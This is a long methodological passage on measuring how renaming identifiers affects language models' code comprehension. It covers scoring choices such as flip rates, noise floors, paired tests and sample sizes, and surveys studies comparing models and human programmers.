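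The same design would work for models. Suppose a tester changes `>` to `<` in the running example. Without a description, the result is a correct function that counts falls. If every version includes the sentence "This function should count how often a value is higher than the one before it", the change is a defect regardless of the names. The sentence should avoid the original identifiers.

The table compares the tasks by what a drop after renaming can show, and by whether experiments on people provide a baseline.

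| Task | Does the renamed code settle the answer? | What a drop can show | Human data on changed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting output | Yes, if no code is missing | More mistakes in working out what the program does | Yes, on accuracy and time (Nguyen and colleagues) |
| Identifying a variable's type | Only for some variables | Difficulty working out the type without a familiar name | No close equivalent |
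| Identifying a variable's role | Usually | Difficulty recognising how the program uses a variable | Programmers have sorted variables by role, but not to test renaming |
| Finding a defect, with the purpose stated | Yes | Difficulty comparing behaviour with a stated purpose | Yes, mainly on speed (Hofmeister and colleagues; Schankin and colleagues) |
| Finding a defect, with no purpose stated | Often not | Possibly only that the intention is missing | No close equivalent |
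| Finding a syntax error | Yes | That names affect even surface reading | Yes, with no difference detected (the same two groups) |
| Matching or searching by description | Only if the description sticks to behaviour | Loss of shared words, or less willingness to confirm a match | No close equivalent |
| Summarising | Behaviour yes, purpose sometimes | Loss of information about purpose, or failure to recognise it | Yes, on explanations of purpose (Lawrie and colleagues; Avidan and Feitelson) |
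| Completing a function | Often not | Dependence on names for what the code should do | No close equivalent |

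## Scoring the test

The simplest score for a renaming test is the difference between a model's accuracy on the original programs and its accuracy on the renamed ones. That difference can be close to zero even when many individual answers have changed. Answers can also change for reasons unrelated to names, because a model may answer the same question differently the second time.

### Losses, gains and the net change

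Suppose a model predicts the output of 200 programs, and gets 160 right with the original names and 150 right after renaming.

| | Right after renaming | Wrong after renaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| Wrong before | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, a net loss of 5 percentage points. The flip rate is 24/160, or 15%, which excludes the 14 programs the model got right only after renaming. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) instead defines "flip rate" as changes in either direction as a share of all items, which here would be 38/200, or 19%. Publishing the four counts in the middle of the table lets readers calculate either figure.

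McNemar's test checks whether the net loss could be due to chance. It uses only the 38 programs whose result changed. If renaming made no difference on average, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 14 would then happen about 14% of the time (p ≈ 0.14), so this result is weak evidence that renaming lowered the model's accuracy.

The test is paired, so it compares the two answers to each program. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing when two models answer the same questions, and the same reasoning applies when one model answers two versions. Some programs are hard under any names, and pairing removes that source of variation. In the example, the standard error of the 5-point loss is 3.1 points with pairing and 4.2 without it. The paired 95% interval runs from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 11.

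Flip rates have no direct human equivalent, because a person who has worked out a program's output will remember something about it when the renamed version appears. Nguyen and colleagues never showed a student the same function twice for this reason. A comparison with their students therefore has to use the net change in accuracy, and the interval around the human figure is wide.

### Asking again without changing the names

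A model that answers with some randomness will lose some of its correct answers even if nobody changes the program. In an extreme case, a model might have an 80% chance of getting each program right, independently each time. If a tester asked it about the same programs twice, its flip rate, the share of its first correct answers that it lost, would be about 20%. It would also gain a similar number of new correct answers, so its accuracy would hardly change.

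The noise floor is the flip rate when the model is asked about the original programs again. Suppose the model in the worked example loses 12 of its 160 correct answers on this rerun. The noise floor is then 7.5%, and about half of the 24 losses after renaming would probably have happened without it. The model should also gain about 12 correct answers on the rerun, since a second attempt is no better or worse on average. Renaming therefore added roughly 12 losses and 2 gains, which accounts for the net drop of 10.

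The noise floor can be high and varies between studies, so a tester has to measure it with the same model, task and settings. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of an unchanged coding agent on each of 128 tasks, in two sessions of four. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and solved the other 35 in only some runs. Its success rate differed by only 1.17 points between the sessions, but a rough calculation from the published variation suggests that it would fail about 27% of the tasks it had just solved if it tried them again. By contrast, *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that a model judging which of two answers was better reversed only 2.0% of its verdicts on a rerun, and almost none when it had to reply with just a label.

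#### Why a temperature of zero is not enough

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model always takes the most probable one, but *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points out that hardware effects can still change the output from run to run, and that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under test. Suppose renaming lowers a model's chance of giving a correct one-word answer from 60% to 45% on one program, and from 95% to 80% on another. At temperature zero, the model would go from right to wrong on the first program and stay right on the second, although renaming lowered its chance by 15 percentage points on both. Asking several times at the normal temperature would show both declines.

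#### A control edit

Rerunning the original shows how much answers vary when the text stays the same, but not how much they vary when the text is edited at all. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of edits to medical questions. Switching the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's answers, which would have looked like gender bias on its own, but rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%.

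Another experiment compared the effects of several edits with those of repeated sampling and rewording. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edit produced more change than repeated sampling did, but in 12 of those 14 it produced no more than rewording did. The effect also depended on the size of the edit. For one question, rewording 5% of the tokens changed about 6% of answers, and rewording 60% changed about 14%.

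The synonym version is a convenient control for a renaming test because it makes a change of roughly the right size. If neutral names cause many more losses than synonyms do, the missing meaning is a likely reason. In Shen and colleagues' task of matching code to descriptions, synonyms lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 3.6 points and neutral names lowered it by 8.5, so a change of wording alone might account for over two fifths of the larger drop. The control is imperfect in this task because a synonym can remove a word that the code shared with its description.

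A control edit is needed even without random sampling, as the naming-style changes in *TokDrift* showed. *perturber* (2026) reports a similar result for multiple-choice science questions, where the option a model ranked most probable counted as its answer. One kind of small, accidental-looking edit changed about fifty of each model's answers but left its accuracy almost unchanged.

### How many programs the test needs

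In the worked example, the test had only about a 37% chance of detecting a true drop of 5 points. Miller gives a formula for the number of items that a paired comparison needs. For a significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the drop, it is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / *d*²

where *d* is the drop and *v* is the variance of the change from one program to the next. If each program counts as −1 for a loss, +1 for a gain and 0 for no change, the variance is the share of programs that changed minus the square of the drop:

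- *v* = 38/200 − 0.05² = 0.1875
- *n* = 7.85 × 0.1875 / 0.0025 ≈ 590

An unpaired test, with different programs in each version, would need about 1,090 programs per version. Before collecting data, a tester can estimate *v* from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, which found that *v* was usually close to *p*(1 − *p*) for pairs of models on many tests, where *p* is the accuracy. At 80% accuracy, *v* would be 0.16 and a paired test would need about 500 programs. Because *v* may be different for two versions of the same program, a small pilot would give a better estimate.

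Asking about each program several times reduces the number of programs needed. In Wang's analysis, prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the prediction noise. On CRUXEval, the output-prediction test by Gu and colleagues, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2.

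Suppose that in the worked example, rerunning the model on the original programs makes 12 correct answers wrong and 12 wrong answers correct. Then 24 of 200 answers, or 0.12, change without any renaming. If answers to the renamed programs are equally variable, prediction noise accounts for 0.12 of the total variance of 0.1875, leaving 0.0675 for differences between programs in the effect of renaming. Averaging five answers to each version reduces the prediction noise to 0.024 and the total to 0.0915. The test then needs about 290 programs instead of 590. It needs more answers overall, about 2,900 instead of 1,200, but suitable programs are often harder to find than extra answers.

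When there are several answers per program, the net change is the difference in average accuracy between the original and renamed versions. The tester can estimate the flip rate by comparing every answer about the original with every answer about the renamed version, and the noise floor by comparing the original answers with one another.

### A test on hardware code

*Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (Aditi, 2026) shows how much a net score can hide. SystemVerilog is a language for designing computer chips, and an assertion is a statement about how a design must behave. For each assignment (a line that stores a value), the models had to write an assertion giving the exact conditions under which it happens, which the code alone determines. For example, if the code is "if `a`, set `x` to `y`; otherwise, if `b`, set `x` to `z`",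 the second assignment happens only when `a` is false and `b` is true.

Aditi replaced the identifiers in 40 programs, which contained 295 assignments, with neutral names such as `id_000`. She then restored the original names in the models' assertions and used a scoring program to check whether the conditions were logically equivalent to the correct ones. Both models were small and ran in compressed form on a laptop-class chip.

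| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Lost | Gained | Change in accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 206 | 203 | 21 | 18 | −1.0 point | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 159 | 188 | 31 | 60 | +9.8 points | 19.5% |

Renaming had almost no effect on Qwen's overall accuracy and improved DeepSeek's. But a tenth of the answers Qwen had gotten right before renaming became wrong afterward, as did nearly a fifth of DeepSeek's. Aditi suggests that neutral names may remove misleading cues in some programs and useful ones in others, but says the experiment can't establish the cause.

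DeepSeek's improvement is also less certain than it looks, because the 295 assignments are not independent. Assignments in the same program share its code and the model's single response, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If we ignore this, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.003, and the 95% interval runs from a gain of 4 points to a gain of 16. Aditi allowed for it with a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples of whole programs. Her interval is about twice as wide, running from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 21.6, so it includes zero.

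The flip rates also lack a measured noise floor, because each model answered only once per version, at temperature zero. Two other edits in the experiment could serve as controls. Reversing the order of conditions, such as turning `a && b` into `b && a`, produced flip rates of 9.7% for Qwen and 16.1% for DeepSeek, close to those for renaming. Adding unnecessary parentheses produced higher rates, 21.8% and 27.0%. The edits differ in size and perhaps in how hard they make the code to read, but the results give little reason to think that the models were more sensitive to names than to other changes in the text.

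Changing a prompt can make a model fail problems it had solved (losses) and solve problems it had failed (gains), and the two do not always balance. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) gave ten models programming problems and made the wording vaguer, sometimes also renaming functions and parameters. On 1,055 contest problems, the average model had 43 losses and 41 gains. On HumanEval (164 short problems), it had about 20 losses and 8 gains. Akli and colleagues argue that some of the original wording in the contest problems had prompted the wrong method, and they found 33 problems on which at least two models improved and none got worse. But random instability would also produce nearly equal gains and losses, and with ten models, some problems would show improvements and no losses by chance.

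### Whether the wrong answers follow the names

None of these scores shows whether misleading names pulled a model towards a particular mistake. A directional test does, by comparing the wrong answers with what the names suggest. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe a clear case in code that a user had given to a model:

```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
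  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies this by 10, rounds down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. The model Gemma-3-27B described it as between 2 and 9, which would make sense if 2 were the minimum and the result had to stay below a maximum of 10. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`. Because the researchers had searched for unexpected behaviour, these counts don't measure how often such errors occur, but they are strong evidence that the names caused this one.

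Shen and colleagues ran a directional test on many programs. For each function, models chose between the correct description and a description of the donor program that had supplied the misleading names. The table gives the share of correct choices.

| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
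| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

The drop in score from original to neutral names measures the effect of losing helpful names. The further drop with misleading names measures the effect of their false suggestions, which neutral names lack. LLaMA3-70B lost no points with neutral names but 25 with misleading ones, so it could choose correctly without helpful names but was misled by false ones. GPT-3.5-turbo lost 11 points with neutral names and another 29 with misleading ones, so both effects lowered its score.

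A choice between two descriptions still can't fully separate being misled from being confused, because every wrong choice is the donor's description, even when the model is guessing. GPT-3.5-turbo's 52% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. A third, unrelated description would help, because a confused model should choose it about as often as the donor's, while a misled model should prefer the donor's.

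Shen and colleagues made a similar comparison with summaries. Under misleading names, the models' summaries were still closest to the correct description, but they were closer to the donor's description than to an unrelated one. The models had mixed some of the donor's meaning into their answers.

In one code-completion example, the original function calculated how far numbers lie from their average. The test used names such as `even_odd_count` in the opening lines, which already computed the average. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference. It had completed the function correctly with neutral names.

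Before running the model on an output-prediction task, the tester should write down the answer that the misleading names suggest, such as 9 in the `find_maximum` example. The score is how much more often the model gives that answer under misleading names than under neutral ones. The neutral version is necessary because a model may reach the suggested answer by accident. The tester should choose an input for which the suggested answer differs from both the correct answer and the likely results of a miscount.

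### What to report

A report on a renaming test should let readers check whether the names caused the change, and how precisely the test measured it.

- The number of programs in each cell of the before-and-after table. Every version should contain the same programs.

- The number of answers per program, the temperature and the noise floor, along with the result of a control edit such as synonyms.

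- Intervals clustered by program, particularly if the test asks about several inputs or lines in each one. In Miller's examples from other kinds of test, clustering made standard errors up to three times larger. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that calculates clustered errors and the number of items a test needs.

- Separate results for each kind of name. An average across neutral and misleading names would hide the difference between losing help and being misled. A test of four models under five kinds of name makes 20 comparisons with the original, and on average one would fall below p = 0.05 by chance even if names had no effect. The report should correct for this, which *evalci* can also do.

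- Accuracy on the original programs, to reveal floor and ceiling effects. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le and colleagues included two small models that scored between 3% and 6% on every version, so they had almost nothing to lose. At the other extreme, LLaMA3-70B's 98.63% in the two-description task left little room to see a benefit from good names. Neutral names did lower its accuracy in the harder task of judging one description at a time.

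## What renaming does to models that predict program output

Researchers first renamed identifiers to attack models. Shen and colleagues list several attacks on early code models, including MHM, which finds names that fool the model by repeated random sampling, and ALERT, which uses an evolutionary search. A successful attack proves that some set of names can fool a model, but it reveals little about how often ordinary new names would, because the attacker keeps searching until something works. Later experiments mostly choose the new names in advance and measure the effect.

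### Swapping names that Python defines

One influential early result came from a different kind of change. Miceli Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger they are, the Harder they Fail*, exchanged the names of two of Python's built-in functions and asked models to write code that took the exchange into account. In this example, the correct last line looks wrong:

```python
len, print = print, len
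def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
    len(print(x))
```

After the first line, `print` measures a length and `len` displays it. In a conversation that Miceli Barone and colleagues reproduce, a chat model still wrote `print(len(x))`, which would display `x` and then stop with an error. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, also failed, even with hints from the user. For some of the models tested, larger versions were more confident in their wrong code, an example of inverse scaling.

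Unlike a renaming, a swap gives new meanings to names that Python itself defines, so the model has to write different code from usual. A swap also conflicts with a much stronger pattern in the training data, since almost every Python program there uses `print` to print. A model that fails this test did not apply an explicit redefinition, but it might still keep track of a program in which `price` had become `var4`.

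There is little recent evidence on swapped names. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) describes a single run in which Claude Opus 4.6 detected from the form of the data that a program's names for nodes and edges had been swapped. Those names were chosen by a programmer, which makes them easier to doubt than Python's own names.

### Four kinds of new name

In *When Names Disappear*, Le and colleagues asked four models to predict the output of 37 Python classes from ClassEval and 96 contest solutions from LiveCodeBench. They chose programs with high cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. The classes scored at least 15 and the contest solutions at least 6. By comparison, the `count_rises` function would score 4.

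The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on a single attempt, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Original | Neutral | Unrelated field | Misleading | Confusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classes** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 88.2 | 83.7 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 79.9 | 80.8 | 72.0 |
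| **Contest solutions** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 72.1 | 82.3 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 89.7 | 93.8 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 97.2 | 91.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 63.9 | 75.5 | 56.4 |

Accuracy fell in 31 of the 32 comparisons with the original names, but many of the drops were small. GPT-4o's loss of 6.4 points on classes with neutral names is between two and three of the 37 programs. If the variance of the change is about *p*(1 − *p*), the rule of thumb used earlier to plan a test, the standard error is about 7 points for the classes and 4 for the contest solutions. By that estimate, the 6.4-point loss could easily be chance, but GPT-4o's loss of 14.2 points on contest solutions with confusable names is unlikely to be.

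Confusable names lowered accuracy more than misleading ones in six of the eight rows, including all four for contest solutions. This is some evidence against the idea that models infer the output from the names, since names that suggest the wrong behaviour should then lower accuracy most. For GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, misleading names in contest solutions lowered accuracy less than neutral ones did.

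A model that traces the program but sometimes mixes up its variables would produce this pattern, since `compute_max` and `total` are easier to tell apart than `lIIll` and `lIlIl`. Rare names and unusual tokens could also explain it, and some of the misleading names may have been too vague to suggest a particular output.

Giving the models more attempts distinguishes occasional slips from lasting failures. With neutral names, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on classes fell by 4.5 points on a single attempt, but the share it got right at least once in three attempts fell only from 92.7% to 92.5%. Renaming had made it less reliable on programs it could still solve. GPT-4o's three-attempt score fell from 84.6% to 75.4%, so renaming seems to have made some programs harder for it to solve even with repeated attempts.

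### Whether names bring back remembered answers

Le and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o could trace a program with confusable names line by line and reach the right answer, though its accuracy over many programs fell. They suspected that some of its correct answers before the renaming had come from memory. Both collections of programs are public, so a model may have seen a program in training with its input and output, and might recall the output just from a familiar name.

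To test this, they had GPT-4o write new inputs for each program, chosen so that the correct output differed from the one in the original dataset. They removed programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a wrong answer could match the old output by chance. Then they counted how often a model gave the old output for the new input.

The table shows these counts for three models on contest solutions, next to the change in accuracy on the original inputs.

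| Model | Old answers: original names | Old answers: confusable | Old answers: misleading | Accuracy change: confusable | Accuracy change: misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 5 | 2 | −14.2 | −0.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9 | 5 | 3 | −23.8 | −4.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −7.5 | −2.1 |

The classes produced hardly any old answers: one from GPT-4o and two from DeepSeek V3, all with the original names.

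Some of the answers that match the old output could be ordinary mistakes. Suppose the old input to `count_rises` was `[4, 7, 5, 6, 9, 8]`, which gives 3, and the new one is `[4, 7, 5, 6, 9, 10]`, which gives 4. A model that misses one rise will answer 3 even if it doesn't remember the old output. But the models make more errors after renaming, so mistakes of this kind should become more common, and instead the number of old answers fell. For GPT-4o, the fall from 13 to 2 is also unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01, if the questions are independent). The experiment is therefore fair evidence that familiar names sometimes lead a model to repeat an output it remembers.

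The drop in old answers after renaming is weak evidence that lost memories explain the lower accuracy. Misleading names removed nearly all of GPT-4o's old answers, yet its accuracy on the original inputs fell by only 0.6 points. Confusable names left more of the old answers in place, but accuracy fell by 14.2 points. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old answer on the contest solutions but still lost 7.5 points under confusable names. The models seem to have been able to work out most of the outputs they may have remembered, and confusable names seem to have lowered accuracy for some other reason.

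A more direct test would compare accuracy on old and new inputs under both sets of names. If names mainly help the model recall outputs, renaming should lower accuracy on the old inputs and make little difference on the new ones. If names help the model keep track of the program, renaming should lower accuracy on both.

*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* offers another check by rerunning a model on scrambled copies of the same programs. A scrambled program no longer specifies the original computation, so a model that still gave the original output would have to be remembering it or guessing.

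A name can also lead a model to rely on general knowledge. In an example from *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), a model given a method named `binomialCoefficient` applies the textbook formula instead of following the code. The formula would also give the right output for new inputs, so the memory experiment would not detect this shortcut.

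Coding agents also show signs of relying on memory in larger projects. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) examines agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults from public Python projects. After the researchers removed familiar features of the projects, the agents did worse and spent more of their effort exploring the code and finding the right place to change. The researchers attribute the loss to dependence on familiar cues, but part of it may arise because the altered code is harder to navigate. In Ceccato and colleagues' experiments, students attacking renamed programs they had never seen before also had trouble finding the right code.

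### Answering at once and working through the steps

How much renaming lowers accuracy also depends on whether the model works through the program before it answers. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on 800 questions from CRUXEval and 479 from LiveCodeBench. They removed comments from every version of the programs and tested renaming by replacing names with placeholders such as `Var_1`. When the models had to answer directly, renaming lowered accuracy by an average of 2.4 points on CRUXEval and 8.2 on LiveCodeBench.

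After renaming, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 1.7 points on CRUXEval and 16.8 on LiveCodeBench. Lam and colleagues attribute the difference to function names. Every CRUXEval function is named `f`, so renaming removes only the names of variables and parameters. In LiveCodeBench, it also removes function names like `makeSmallestPalindrome`. This explanation is plausible, but the collections differ in other ways. A model wrote the CRUXEval functions, while the LiveCodeBench programs are people's solutions to public problems, which models are more likely to have memorised.

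Other edits hurt the models' performance as much as renaming did, or more. The table gives the average loss in percentage points for the 17 models when they answered directly.

| Change to the program | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| More complicated conditions | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Useless code | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| All three together | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| Misleading comments | 12.0 | 16.0 |

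Misleading comments, which add false information, were more harmful than neutral names in both collections.

Larger models generally held up better when the researchers combined the edits or added misleading text, but size made no consistent difference for renaming alone. On LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost more than the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku (16.8 points against 9.3), while the largest and smallest Llama 3.1 models lost about the same (3.9 and 4.3). The inverse scaling that Miceli Barone and colleagues saw with swapped functions therefore did not hold generally for renamed programs.

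The models lost less accuracy when they wrote out their steps. With all three edits applied together, they lost an average of 24.6% of their original accuracy when they answered directly and 14.6% when they worked step by step. GPT-4o's loss fell from 19.7% to 4.9%.

Reasoning models, which write out such steps by default, lost almost no accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B scored between 93% and 100% on the original programs, and the three edits together lowered their scores by at most 1.75 points. But the models used between 50% and 143% more reasoning tokens on the edited programs, an increase that accuracy scores don't show. The students in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment also needed more time for the changed versions.

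These results help explain why DeepSeek V3 lost 16.4 points on LiveCodeBench when Lam and colleagues made it answer directly, but only 0.7 points with neutral names in the experiment by Le and colleagues. Its starting score was also much higher in the second experiment (99.3% against 67.8%), which suggests that it could work through the code before answering. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different selections of programs. But GPT-4o lost similar amounts in both experiments (9.6 and 7.4 points), so being able to work through the code does not protect every model.

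### Translating, attacking and restoring renamed code

Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, also tested newer models on renamed programs, but for translation rather than output prediction. They asked seven models to translate short programs from four languages into Python, and ran each translation to check it. They protected the programs in five ways, two of which only renamed identifiers. Averaged over the five methods, protection lowered GPT-4.1's success rate from 92.9% to 90.0% but raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's from 88.3% to 90.5%. For Java, where they report each method separately, the seven models averaged 54.1% on the original programs and 58.2% on programs with names such as `v0` and `v1`.

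One weak model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, rose by 13 points on protected code across the four languages. A jump that large can raise the average of seven models, so the higher average does not mean that neutral names help in general. Translation is also less demanding than output prediction, because a model can often convert one statement at a time without working out any values.

Names still mattered in some cases. When `low`, `high` and `mid` in a binary search became `a`, `b` and `c`, GPT-4.1 got the loop condition wrong in its translation. It translated the code correctly once the names were restored. But when Wen and colleagues had each model restore the protected code before translating it, six of the seven did worse than when they translated it directly. Restoring the code gave the models another chance to make mistakes, such as stopping a loop one step early.

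Agents that can run code seem to rely on names even less. Honarvar and colleagues tested 13 set-ups, with models including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on families of security puzzles. The agents succeeded in 98.0% of 1,040 attempts at the original puzzles and 97.3% of 1,040 attempts at the renamed ones. The researchers had picked puzzles that earlier models could solve, and some required little more than running a file, so renaming had little to disrupt.

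Renaming cost more when the code was already cluttered:

| Code added to the puzzle | Original names | Renamed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.3% | 0.7 |
| Conditions | 95.1% | 91.0% | 4.1 |
| Functions | 94.3% | 89.4% | 4.9 |
| Loops | 88.5% | 81.2% | 7.3 |
| Loops, conditions, functions and comments | 64.0% | 55.7% | 8.3 |

The 90% intervals for the last pair overlap, but the differences are all in the same direction. Original names may help an agent tell the real program from the additions. In the experiment, 97.9% of failures happened because an agent reached its 200,000-token limit, and 1.1% because it submitted wrong answers. A higher limit might therefore have reduced the effect.

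#### Wrong names beside correct comments

A model can repeat a false name without treating it as true. Guzmán Lorenzo took a JavaScript program that simulates objects pushing one another apart and replaced some of its names with false ones. He called the strength of the repulsion `attraction` and the damping, which slows the objects down, `amplification`. He then obfuscated the program and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to restore readable code.

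Claude kept false names in all eight of the basic runs. Yet in 15 of the 17 runs checked for this, it described the operation correctly, for instance writing "Repulsion force strength" next to `attraction`. Telling it to check every name against the mathematics made no difference in any of 12 runs. When asked for a fresh version of the program instead, it kept `attraction` in one run out of five and `amplification` in none. Results were similar for a second program, which finds routes.

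The correct comments show that the model could work out what the code did. It may have treated restoration like translation, where a faithful version keeps the source's terms even when they are odd. When the code was readable from the start, the model corrected false names, though each of those cases was tried only once. A directional test that scored only the names in the restored code would have counted the restoration runs as failures of understanding.

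The study covers two programs. One person designed the tests and judged the comments, knowing which names were false. The results are a reason to look at a model's explanations as well as its code, but they don't show how often other models would behave this way.

### The newest models tested

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) gives the most recent results on output prediction by leading models. It replaced names in CRUXEval programs with names drawn at random from 50 popular Python projects, favouring common ones, so the new names were familiar but did not fit the code. It also tested other edits that preserved behaviour, new inputs, and a longer prompt that told the model to track types and watch for errors.

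| Model | Original | Renamed | Other edits | New inputs | Original code and inputs, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% | 87.9% | 96.6% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% | 76.4% | 79.6% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by 0.9 points under renaming, which was not significant. GPT-5.2's fell by 23.5 points, but this drop can't be attributed to names, because its accuracy fell by almost as much when only the prompt changed, with the same names, code and inputs. Spiess and colleagues treat the drop under renaming as a sign that the model is sensitive to superficial changes.

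One possible explanation is that GPT-5.2 had memorised the published CRUXEval questions and benefited only when they appeared in their usual form. With the longer prompt, it scored about the same on the original inputs (76.2%) as on new ones (76.0%), as we would expect if it had lost that advantage. It may also have reasoned less in some runs than in others, since the models ran on their default settings. The longer prompt also led the model to predict error messages for programs that ran normally, but this affected only about 4% of the answers it had previously got right. Any renaming test would benefit from a control with the original names and a reworded prompt.

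*CTE-Bench* (2026) uses a different control. It tests how well models predict the responses of altered simulated software to a series of calls. The researchers ran Kimi K2.5 twice on the original programs and twice on renamed copies. Renaming lowered the model's accuracy by 2.7 points on the steps where the alteration mattered.

The new names seem mainly to have made the model's answers less consistent. In repeat runs, two runs on the renamed programs agreed with each other 4.8 points less often than two runs on the originals. An original run and a renamed run agreed as often as two renamed runs did. If the new names had pushed the model towards particular answers, the renamed runs should have agreed more with each other than with the originals. The researchers add that renaming removed general words such as `withdraw` along with library-specific names, so the loss does not measure the model's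 memory of that library.

Good results on short functions may not carry over to harder settings. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on code placed within a long text. As the relevant code moved towards the middle of the text, median accuracy fell by 53% on CRUXEval and by 93% on a new task designed to be harder to solve by matching patterns. They did not study renaming, but a model that predicts the output of a ten-line function correctly after renaming might still depend on names to follow code in a large project.

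No one appears to have published a renaming test of output prediction for the strongest models of late 2026, such as the GPT-6 and Claude Fable families. The newest leading models with such results are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which date from the end of 2025. For Claude, the closest recent result is the small and uncertain loss that Bisharat and colleagues measured when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote TLA+ specifications.

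## Comparing people and models on the same programs

Few experiments on models have included people, and the naming experiments on people mostly used different programs and tasks from those given to models. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le and colleagues gave seven small language models the 20 functions that Nguyen and colleagues had given to students, in the same five versions. They concluded that reasoning models have trouble with the same code as people, and that other models don't. Using the same programs removes a large source of doubt, but other conditions still differed between the students and the models, in some cases enough to affect the results.

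### What has to match besides the programs

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes how mismatched conditions misled researchers studying grammar. People had outperformed models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, but a later researcher, Lampinen, pointed out that only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. With a modest amount of similar preparation, the models did as well as the people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had faced.

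The table compares the conditions for the students and the models.

| | Students | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 20 functions in five versions | The same |
| Answers per version of each function | About six, from different students | 25 from each model |
| Instructions | One question format | 21 prompts, such as requests to answer quickly, trace each line or check the answer |
| Allowance | 75 minutes for 12 questions, with pencil and paper | From no limit down to 50 tokens |
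| Marking | People judged near misses | Exact match only |

The difference in marking probably lowered the models' scores, since a model got no credit for a correct list in a slightly wrong format. This matters less when measuring how much scores changed after renaming, because the same rule applied to every version. The functions also come from a public collection, so the models may have seen them in training.

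The 50-token allowance matters more, because it is roughly a sentence or two, too little to trace even the six numbers in the `count_rises` example. Le and colleagues found that tight limits cut the strongest reasoning models' odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 12. The main results average over all 21 prompts, of which 14 encouraged quick answers and seven encouraged careful ones.

### The scores, and what the prompts did to them

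The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each version. The last column shows how closely each model's accuracy on individual items followed the students' accuracy.

| | Original | Neutral | Misleading | Altered control flow | Altered control flow, neutral | Correlation with students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Students** | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 31.1 | – |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | | | |
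| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 | 0.37 |
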